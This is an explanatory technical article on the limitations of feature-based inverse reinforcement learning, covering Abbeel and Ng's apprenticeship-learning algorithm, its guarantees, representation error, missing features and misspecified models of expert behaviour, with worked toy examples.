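# Limitations of feature-based inverse reinforcement learning: linear rewards, mixture policies and stopping rules

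## What does feature-based inverse reinforcement learning do, and what does it promise?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward that the agent is trying to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, a numerical score for each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. The inverse problem arises when nobody can write down the reward with confidence but somebody can perform the task. Feature-based methods narrow the search by assuming that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities that a designer picks in advance. The standard method of this kind comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

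Abbeel and Ng's motivating example was highway driving. A competent driver keeps a safe following distance, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and does not change lanes too often. Many people can drive this way, but Abbeel and Ng did not believe that they themselves could assign numerical weights to these goals. They wrote that designers often adjust the reward by hand until it produces the desired behaviour. Conversations with engineers in industry and their own work with robots had persuaded them that the difficulty of specifying a reward by hand was a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning.

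### Highway driving as a Markov decision process

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, a state describes the road at one instant. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. Its five actions are steering into any one of the three lanes and driving off the road on the left or on the right.

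A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If these probabilities depend only on the current state, and not on the time or earlier events, the policy is stationary. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps after the start multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the start, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, so a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over starting states and chance events during the run.

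A feature is a number between 0 and 1 computed from a state. The simulator had fifteen of them. Five indicated the car's lateral position (three lanes and the two verges), and ten indicated the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in car lengths, with a distance of zero meaning a collision. Writing φ(s) for the vector of all k features in state s, a linear reward has the form

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

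The weights w are the unknowns. A negative weight on the collision feature and a small positive one on the right lane would describe a cautious driver who prefers to keep right. Everything below also holds if the features depend on the action as well as the state.

### Why infer a reward, and why the answer is ambiguous

Learning a reward can help in situations that the expert never met. The alternative is to use supervised learning to map states directly to the expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly from example routes. A robot that copies the expert's actions learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at an intersection missing from the examples. If it has learned a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can still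 choose a route there. Replaying the expert's path would fail immediately on a highway, because the pattern of traffic is different on every trip.

Arora and Doshi (2018) add in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in the environment, such as in how noisy the actions are, can make a learned policy useless while the reward is still valid. The applications they list include predicting taxi routes and flying a model helicopter, which learned advanced manoeuvres using a 24-feature reward inferred from an expert pilot's flying. The method has also attracted interest in AI safety. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, attribute that interest mostly to Stuart Russell, who proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values.

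Behaviour does not determine reward, however. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated this as the central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Oh teaches the same derivation at Seoul National University in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If reward depends only on the state, the agent collects the same reward for the present state whatever it does, so its actions differ only in where they lead. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks leads to a next state with an expected value at least as high as any other action would give. If the reward is zero everywhere, all values are zero and every policy meets this condition, including the expert's.

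Ruling out the all-zero reward does not help much, because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Demonstrations can also leave out important information. In an example from *Goal completion*, a post on AI control that builds on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, a rocket has to dock with a space station. Accelerating at strength 2 makes some passengers uncomfortable and carries a penalty of 10, while accelerating at strength 3 kills some of them and carries a penalty of 1,000. The expert pilot uses neither, so a learner can infer that both are undesirable but cannot tell which is worse, or by how much.

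Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They find that it can be identified in problems with entropy regularisation (a bonus for acting randomly), but this requires demonstrations for the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates using two preferences that are reasonable but not supported by the data. They looked for the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones. They also added a penalty on the sum of absolute rewards, which pushes the answer towards rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

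Abbeel and Ng largely set aside the problem of finding the right reward. They wanted a policy that does about as well as the expert, which may not require the right reward. Arora and Doshi reach a similar position by considering how to measure success. Comparing the learned and true rewards numerically is misleading, since two rewards that differ by a constant are equivalent in practice, while two that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also misleading, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They settle on comparing the policies' values under the true reward. The relevant quantity is then the performance gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learned policy's, both under the true reward. The difficulty is keeping this gap small without knowing the true reward.

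### Value is a weighted sum of feature counts

Linearity makes this possible. Take any policy π and write out its value under the reward w·φ:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

The second expression substitutes the linear reward. The third moves the weights outside the sum and the expectation, which is possible because they do not vary with time or chance. The remaining factor, μ(π), is a vector of k numbers, each the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy. These numbers are the policy's feature counts, which many papers call feature expectations.

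An invented three-lane road with no other traffic illustrates the identity. The discount factor is 0.9, and the car starts in the left lane and can be in any lane from the next step on. The two features are "in the right lane" and "in the middle lane". Always choosing the right lane gives feature counts of (9, 0), since 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Always choosing the middle lane gives (0, 9), and staying left gives (0, 0). Suppose the expert picks the right lane with probability 2/3 and the middle lane with probability 1/3 at each step. The expert's feature counts are then (6, 3). If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the expert's value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. The expert's driving affects this value only through the feature counts.

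A policy's value under a linear reward therefore depends only on its feature counts. Two policies with equal counts have equal value under every w, including the unknown true w.

Exact equality is too much to ask of an algorithm, so Abbeel and Ng need a version for near misses. Write μ_E for the expert's feature counts and suppose that the learned policy's counts lie within a distance ε of them, in the ordinary Euclidean sense. Then

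|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the absolute value of an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second requires the Euclidean length of w to be at most 1. This follows from Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, because a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The same assumption keeps every reward between −1 and 1, since the features lie between 0 and 1.

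The guarantee gets around the ambiguity because it holds for all such w at once. On the toy road, a policy's counts of (5.7, 2.6) differ from the expert's by (−0.3, −0.4), a distance of 0.5. The policy's value is therefore within 0.5 of the expert's whether the true reward favours the right lane, the middle lane or neither. The expert need not be optimal, since the guarantee compares the policy only with what the expert actually achieves.

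### The algorithm

The remaining step is to find a policy with the right feature counts. The counts depend on the policy through the whole dynamics of the environment, so one cannot solve for the policy directly. Reinforcement learning can, however, find the best policy for any given reward, and Abbeel and Ng use it as a subroutine. The main version of their method, the max-margin algorithm, works as follows.

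1. Estimate the expert's feature counts μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its counts.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert most outdoes every policy found so far. The margin t is the amount by which the expert beats the best of those policies under these weights.
3. If t is at most the tolerance ε, stop.
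4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute the new policy's feature counts, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

Demonstrations are finite, so in practice each sum in step 1 ends when the demonstration does. Discounting makes this harmless. With γ = 0.9, all the steps after the first 22 together add less than 1 to a feature's sum.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It produces a guess at what the expert might be after, given that the policies so far have not matched the expert. It does this by finding the widest gap between the expert's counts, treated as a point, and the points for those policies. Support vector machines, a standard tool for classification, solve the same problem when they separate two groups of data, so their software can be used here. Step 4 tests the guess by looking for a policy that does very well under the guessed reward.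 If there is one, it joins the set, and the next guess has to account for the expert not behaving that way either.

The algorithm takes three passes on the toy road. It starts with the always-left policy, whose counts are (0, 0). The weights that most favour the expert's (6, 3) over that policy lie in the direction of (6, 3), about (0.89, 0.45), and give a margin of 6.7. The right lane has the highest reward under these weights, so step 4 produces the always-right policy, with counts (9, 0). On the second pass, the weights must favour the expert over both policies. The best choice is (0, 1), which scores the expert at 3 and both policies at 0, so the margin falls to 3. The optimal policy is now always-middle, with counts (0, 9). On the third pass, no weights favour the expert over all three policies, because the expert beats always-right only if the middle lane has the larger weight and beats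 always-middle only if the right lane does. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops.

The output is the whole set of policies. For any weights that satisfy the assumption, at least one policy in the set has a value no more than ε below the expert's, but which one depends on the weights. If the true weights on the toy road are (0.2, 0.8), the expert's policy has a value of 3.6, always-right has 1.8 and always-middle has 7.2. To decide how the system should act, Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person inspect the policies and choose one, or using a mixture policy, which draws one at random at the start of each run. The probabilities for the draw are chosen to bring the average feature counts as close as possible to the expert's.

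The second version, the projection algorithm, avoids the optimisation in step 2. It keeps a single running point, which starts at the first policy's counts, and its weights are the expert's counts minus that point. It finds the best policy for those weights, then moves the running point along the line towards the new policy's counts, to the place nearest the expert's counts. The remaining distance replaces t. This version needs less computation per pass but discards some information. On the toy road, after the same two new policies, the running point is still 1.66 from the expert, while the max-margin version has reached zero. But in Abbeel and Ng's test on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, the two versions converged at similar speeds over 40 runs, with the projection version slightly faster.

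### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Two theorems turn the procedure into a guarantee. Theorem 1 concerns running time. For any decision process, any k features with values between 0 and 1 and any ε > 0, both versions stop with t ≤ ε after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The number of states does not appear. The proof tracks the distance between the expert's counts and the nearest point that the algorithm can reach by averaging the counts of its policies. That distance starts at no more than √k/(1 − γ), and as long as it exceeds ε each round multiplies it by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), a number below 1.

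For fifteen features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the factor is about 0.9997 and the bound is roughly 11,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee that the algorithm will stop without needing exponentially many rounds than as an estimate of how long a run will take.

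Theorem 2 deals with the fact that nobody knows μ_E exactly. If the expert supplies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops within the number of rounds in Theorem 1 and outputs a policy whose expected return under the true reward is at least the expert's minus ε. The proof splits the tolerance in two. Half of ε covers the error in estimating the expert's counts, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds (it limits how far an average of independent, bounded samples is likely to stray from its mean). The other half covers the gap at which the algorithm stops.

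With the same numbers as before and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. This number is also sufficient but not necessary, and the grid experiment suggests that the requirement can be far lower. In that experiment, the reward depended on which of 64 square regions the agent was in, and most regions had zero reward. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while three simple copying methods needed far more. It needed even fewer when the researchers told it which features had non-zero weight. The conditions were favourable, however. The true reward was linear in the features by construction, and the researchers used it to identify the best policy in the set, whose score they reported.

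Neither theorem guarantees that the algorithm recovers w. Abbeel and Ng state that their method "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", and that the guarantee depends only on matching the feature counts. On the last pass of the toy road example, equal positive weights on the two lanes achieve the best possible margin of zero, and so does the all-zero reward. The algorithm can therefore match the expert's feature counts exactly and still finish with weights that express no preference. This is a problem for anyone who wants the reward itself, whether to explain the expert or to use in a new environment, and such transfer was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward.

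### The method in current teaching, and where its limitations enter

Twenty-two years later, the algorithm is still taught. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, which grew out of a course Stanford has taught every year since 2017, presents it as the first of three approaches to inverse reinforcement learning, before maximum margin planning and maximum entropy methods. Gammelli and colleagues derive the same identity and the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Their pseudocode solves the same problem for w and t, but the last line returns the single policy from the set that best matches the expert's features. In current research, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) introduces inverse reinforcement learning as an underspecified problem and cites Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning as one approach to it.

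The three limitations enter at different points of the procedure. The linear reward enters before step 1, when a designer fixes the features φ and assumes that some w makes w·φ the true reward. The identity between value and w·μ, and everything derived from it, depends on that assumption. The mixture enters at the end, when the algorithm has to turn its set of policies into behaviour. The stopping rule is step 3, where the test t ≤ ε uses only feature counts.

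## Why is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features restrictive?

A linear reward can fail because the true reward combines the chosen features in some way other than a weighted sum, or because it depends on something that no feature measures. In either case, two policies with the same feature counts can have different values under the true reward, so a policy that matches the expert's counts can earn much less reward than the expert.

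### The right features in the wrong form

Suppose a car's situation is described by two features, "fast" and "near pedestrians", each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. Driving fast on an empty road does no harm, and neither does driving slowly past a crowd. The true reward is −1 when both features hold and 0 otherwise.

No weights reproduce this reward. When the car is fast and away from people, a linear reward equals the weight on "fast", so that weight must be 0. When the car is slow and near people, the reward equals the weight on "near pedestrians", which must also be 0. When the car is fast and near people, the reward is the sum of the two weights, which is 0 instead of the required −1.

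The expert drives fast and away from people half of the time, and slowly and near people the other half. Its average features are (0.5, 0.5), and it loses no reward. The imitator drives fast and near people half of the time, and slowly and away from people the other half. Its average features are also (0.5, 0.5), but it loses an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both drivers have feature counts of (5, 5), but the expert's value is 0 and the imitator's is −5.

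Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can produce exactly this imitator. Suppose the car can enter any of the four situations at every step, and the starting policy always stays slow and away from people, which gives counts of (0, 0). The first weight vector points towards the expert's counts of (5, 5), so it rewards both features equally. The optimal policy for those weights always drives fast near people and has counts of (10, 10). The expert's counts lie halfway between those of the two policies, so no weights favour the expert over both. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops whatever the tolerance. The mixture that matches the expert's counts drives fast near people in half of its runs. A person inspecting the two policies would presumably pick the slow one, but only by using knowledge about pedestrians that isn't in the linear reward.

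Thresholds cause the same trouble as interactions. Suppose a single feature measures the distance to the car ahead on a scale from 0 to 1, and only distances below 0.2 are dangerous. A driver who always keeps a distance of 0.5 has the same average as a driver who alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, but only the second driver is ever in danger. Abbeel and Ng's simulator avoided this problem by giving each distance, to the nearest car length, its own feature and therefore its own weight.

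Diminishing returns pose a similar problem. If the benefit of speed grows with its square root, a steady half speed earns a reward of about 0.71 per step, while alternating between standing still and full speed averages only 0.5 per step for the same average speed.

The problem is harder to fix when the reward depends on history. Abbeel and Ng's description of good driving includes not changing lanes too often, yet none of their fifteen features concerns lane changes. A feature of the current state can record which lane the car is in, but not how it got there. Without discounting, a driver who spends a minute in each of two lanes has the same average for each lane feature as one who switches between them at every step. Features that depend on the action as well as the state would allow a penalty for each lane change. They still could not make the fifth change in a minute worse than the first,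 unless the state included a record of recent changes.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments do not test these weaknesses. One of the two researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, and prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learned policies resembled the demonstrations for all five. But separate scores for lanes and distances are enough to describe these styles, so a linear reward could represent them without obvious difficulty. The experiments also had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not report a performance gap.

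### How much a poor fit can cost

The representation error ρ measures how far the best linear reward is from the true one. For any choice of weights, find the state where w·φ(s) differs most from the true reward. The representation error is the smallest that this worst difference can be. With the best weights, the true reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s),

where the residual e(s) lies between −ρ and ρ in every state.

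The value of a policy now has two parts, w·μ(π) and the expected discounted total of the residuals. Subtracting the learned policy's value from the expert's gives

performance gap = w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + E_expert[Σ γ^t e(s_t)] − E_learned[Σ γ^t e(s_t)].

The first term is at most ε, as for a linear reward, provided that w has length at most 1. Each total of residuals is at most ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ρ/(1 − γ) in absolute value. In the worst case the residuals raise the expert's value by that amount and lower the learned policy's by the same amount, so

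performance gap ≤ ε + 2ρ/(1 − γ).

The pedestrian example shows that this bound cannot be improved in general. If we add a feature that always equals 1, every policy has the same count for it, so the counts always match. The best weights are then 1/4 on this constant feature and −1/2 on each of the other two.

| Situation | True reward | Best linear fit | Residual | Expert's share of time | Imitator's share of time |
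|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fast nor near people | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fast only | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Near people only | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | −1 | −3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

No other weights make the largest residual smaller. Under any linear reward, the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same number as the scores for the two middle rows. Under the true reward, the two sums are −1 and 0. The four residuals must account for this difference of 1, so at least one must have a magnitude of 1/4 or more. Hence ρ = 1/4, and with perfectly matched counts the bound is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 per step. The imitator loses exactly that much, because the residual is +1/4 in every situation the expert visits and −1/4 in every situation the imitator visits.

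The absolute values of these weights add up to 1.25, slightly more than Abbeel and Ng allow. But the derivation only requires their Euclidean length to be small enough, and 0.75 is. Without the constant feature, ρ would be 1/3 and the bound would be 0.67 per step, even though the policies and their losses would be the same.

Abbeel and Ng cover this case in two sentences. They write that their algorithm "still enjoys a graceful degradation of performance" when the true reward is not linear, and give the additional loss as O(ρ), which treats 1/(1 − γ) as a constant. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proposes a faster algorithm for the same problem and makes this factor explicit. Its main theorem requires the guaranteed error bound to exceed 2ρ/(1 − γ), plus allowances for imperfect planning, truncated demonstrations and errors in computing feature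 counts. More demonstrations or rounds cannot reduce the ρ term.

Whether the degradation is graceful depends partly on how it is measured. A representation error of ρ = 0.01 adds 0.2 to the bound when γ = 0.9, and 2 when γ = 0.99, the value used in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment. Both additions are 2 per cent of the largest possible return (10 and 100 respectively). But if a designer keeps the tolerance fixed at, say, ε = 0.5 while planning further ahead, the representation error soon dominates the bound.

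The bound is useful when the linear reward is only slightly wrong everywhere. For example, the benefit of speed may be slightly nonlinear, or the middle lane may be slightly more valuable in heavy traffic. The residuals may then never exceed 0.01, in which case the loss per step is at most 0.02 more than the tolerance allows.

The bound is uninformative when the linear reward is almost always right but badly wrong in a rare situation. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and no feature distinguishes the accident from ordinary driving. A linear reward must then give both the same score. A score of −1/2 minimizes the largest error, ρ, which is then 1/2. The resulting bound is a loss of 1 per step, which even a car that hits a pedestrian at every step would satisfy.

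The actual loss depends on how often each policy enters the badly scored situation, and matching the other features does not control that. Averaging over steps can also make such a loss look small. A learned policy that hits a pedestrian once in a thousand steps, when the expert never does, loses an average of 0.001 per step. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, which runs at ten steps a second, that would be an accident every 100 seconds.

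No one can calculate ρ without the true reward, which the designer was unable to write down. Abbeel and Ng answer that a sufficiently rich set of features makes the linear assumption "fairly unrestrictive", since a separate feature for every state and action can represent any reward, but they leave how to construct and select features as an open problem.

### When a feature is missing

The pedestrian accident is an example of the second fault, a missing feature. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied this fault on its own in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. They assume that the true reward is linear in k features, with a weight vector of length 1. A teacher knows all k features, but the learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A selects some of the features. Their motivating example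 is a human driver, who thinks in high-level features of the road, teaching a car that has only distance sensors and cameras.

An example with five cells in a row shows how hand-chosen features can be restrictive. From left to right, the rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step, and the learner observes only whether the agent is in the central cell. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy does the same at the left-hand end and collects the negative rewards. Both policies spend equal time in the central cell, so a learner that matches the expert's feature counts may learn either.

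The example shows that optimal demonstrations are not always the best ones for a learner that lacks features. The teacher can limit the learner's loss by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the centre and then alternates between the central cell and the cell to its right. The learner may still pick up the mirror image, which alternates between the centre and the cell to its left, but this loses much less than the mirror image of the optimal policy.

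Haug and colleagues measure the danger using the differences in feature counts that the learner cannot see. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, which form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the largest value of w*·v over all such vectors of length at most 1, where w* contains the true weights. Haug and colleagues write it as ρ, but we use r here to avoid confusion with the representation error.

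r is the cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and the kernel, and also the length of the weight vector's projection onto the kernel. When the learner observes a subset of the features, r is the square root of the sum of the hidden features' squared weights. If the weights are 0.8 on a visible feature and 0.6 on a hidden one, r = 0.6. If every hidden feature has weight zero, r = 0 and the learner has lost nothing. In the five-cell example, the only visible feature has weight zero, so r = 1, the largest possible value.

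Their main theorem concerns a learner whose feature counts are within ε of the teacher's, as far as the learner can observe them. It states that

performance gap < ε/σ(A) + r · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel. If A selects features, σ(A) equals 1. The proof splits the difference between the two policies' counts into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since the weights have length 1, it changes the value by less than that. The invisible part can be as long as the diameter, and each unit of its length changes the value by at most r.

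Like the earlier bound, the theorem has one term that better matching reduces and one that it doesn't affect. To compare the two bounds, take the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, let both features take the values 0 and 1 independently, let γ = 0.9, and suppose that the learner matches the visible feature perfectly. The hidden feature's counts can differ by at most 10, so the greatest possible loss is 6. The teaching-risk theorem gives up to 0.6 × 14.1, or about 8.5. The representation-error bound gives exactly 6, because the best substitute for the hidden term is a constant 0.3, which is never wrong by more than 0.3. The advantage of the teaching risk is that it depends only on the weights and on A, so the teacher can calculate it without examining every state.

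A missing feature can also make a good expert look suboptimal. Haug and colleagues prove that if r is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except the one that is zero everywhere. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states the set has corners, where the same policy can stay optimal when the weights change slightly, so the result is an idealisation. A companion theorem shows that if r is small, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under at least one reward the learner can express.

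Their proposed remedy is to teach features as well as behaviour. For a human learner this could mean pointing out a quantity that matters, and for a car it could mean installing a sensor. In each round, the teacher chooses from a fixed list the feature that most reduces the teaching risk and adds it to the learner's set. The learner then runs the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with the enlarged set.

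Haug and colleagues ran experiments on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features, they gave learners five random worldviews of each dimension from 1 to 100. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theorem suggests. But many learners also did well when the risk was high, and Haug and colleagues call the bound overly conservative. Learners did well more easily when future rewards were discounted less. They reason that a patient agent only needs to know of some distant reward, while an impatient one has to recognise the rewards nearby.

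In another 100 experiments, with 70 teachable features each, choosing features by teaching risk worked significantly better than choosing them at random. Simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature and keeping the best worked slightly better still, but it is far slower and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns.

These results are more relevant to a teacher than to a designer working alone. In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published with the paper, one referee pointed out that calculating the teaching risk seems to require the true weights, which are usually unknown. Another objected that the theory and experiments covered only the linear setting. Because the true reward was linear in the full feature set, the experiments isolate the effect of missing features and provide no evidence about interactions or thresholds.

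Linear rewards and the idea of asking the teacher for help are both still in use. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that infers a weighted sum of features from human demonstrations. If the person neglects one of the features on the robot's list while demonstrating, the demonstrations contain almost no information about its weight. The method identifies such features and requests new demonstrations aimed at them. It assumes that the list already includes the relevant features, so it does not help when one is missing.

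### When the model of the expert is wrong

Inferring a reward also requires assumptions about how the expert's behaviour relates to it, and these can be wrong even if the features are right. Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can misjudge what actions a person could have taken, what information the person had, and what long-term plans lay behind the actions. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes the person knew this will conclude that the person wanted a walk. If the observer wrongly believes that an action was available, the person will seem to strongly prefer to avoid it.

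In Steinhardt and Evans's worked example, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. They fixed the cost of the work at 1 and inferred how much she valued finishing. The first model assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise. Without noise, she would do the task immediately or not at all, so after six days of waiting the model put a high probability on Alice not caring about the task. When she completed it, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, under which an immediate cost weighs disproportionately more than the same cost tomorrow. It never put a high probability on Alice not caring.

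A model can predict behaviour accurately and still make such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal, but has small errors in how the work leads to it, might predict less accurately. They consider the objection that a sufficiently detailed model would infer the goal from how the person works. They grant that this is reasonable, but note that in language modelling, simple sequence models had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

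Errors of this kind harm the inferred reward more than the copied behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee implies that a policy that matches a procrastinator's feature counts gets about the same value as the procrastinator, however we explain the delay.

Hidden information is the exception, because it can spoil the behaviour too. If a driver brakes on hearing a siren but the learner has no microphone, the learner can brake as often as the driver and still do so at the wrong moments, as in the pedestrian example. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to estimate how much missing information could have influenced the behaviour. It gives each recorded trajectory a single hidden variable that stands for whatever the demonstrator may have known, rather than reconstructing the missing observations. If the estimated amount is small, the data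 can be used later with more confidence.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove theorems about what happens when a learner assumes one behavioural model but the person follows another. They define a behavioural model as a rule that converts a reward into a policy. They count the inferred reward as good enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

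The three standard models of behaviour differ in how much misspecification they tolerate. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, is more robust and recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if the assumed amount of randomness is the only error. The maximum causal entropy model, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, recovers the full ranking only if the size of that bonus is the only error. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

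These standards are strict, since a reward fails them if it gets a single trivial comparison between policies wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error. Their distance between two rewards ignores differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies and runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 1. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of 0.5, which they regard as very large. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. They also proved that small changes in the observed policy can have similarly severe effects under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

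Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Φ therefore can't be inferred from behaviour, and the reward a learner infers may include any Φ. If the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.91 and the true one is 0.9, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step. Where Φ is 1,000, the leftover is 10, which outweighs a true reward that never exceeds 1.

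Using fewer hand-chosen features reduces the ambiguity but increases the risk of representation error. The severe results in the 2024 paper assume that the learner can choose from a very large class of rewards. A weighted sum of fifteen features with bounded weights usually cannot express an arbitrary Φ, so many of the harmful alternatives are unavailable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class might circumvent some of their negative results, but caution that the true reward must remain inside it. Their earlier paper also assumes that the true reward belongs to the restricted class. It finds that requiring rewards to be linear in some features leaves the analysis largely unchanged, though this may remove some of the negative results.

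Later work has extended the analysis and found some conditions under which misspecification is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, unify their earlier results and argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error outside very narrow domains. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents who, like Alice, do not discount exponentially.

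*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion under stronger assumptions. The expert may be slightly mistaken about the objective, or act more randomly or less randomly than the learner assumes, but their behaviour in every environment must fit a single reward close to the true one. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from error due to limited data. The result excludes fully deterministic experts. It also requires the learner's class of rewards to contain both the true reward and the nearby one, so it does not cover the case of a missing feature.

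## Can richer features or a learned reward function remove the restriction?

Abbeel and Ng's extreme case removes the restriction by giving every state-action pair its own feature. Each feature equals 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise, and its weight is the reward for doing so. The pedestrian example needs only four features, one per situation, with a weight of −1 on "fast and near people" and 0 on the rest. This eliminates the representation error, but the learner must determine many more weights.

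### The price of one feature per state

In Theorem 2, the number of demonstrations rises slightly faster than the number of features. The table uses the same settings as before (ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05).

| Choice of features | Number of features, k | Demonstrations that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | 15 | 19,000 |
| Regions of the 128 by 128 grid | 64 | 100,000 |
| One per cell of that grid | 16,384 | 44 million |
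| One per cell and action | 65,536 | 194 million |

More features require more data because errors in separate features add up. To keep the whole vector of k feature counts within ε/2 of the truth, the proof requires each count to be accurate to ε/(2√k), and halving an error takes four times as much data.

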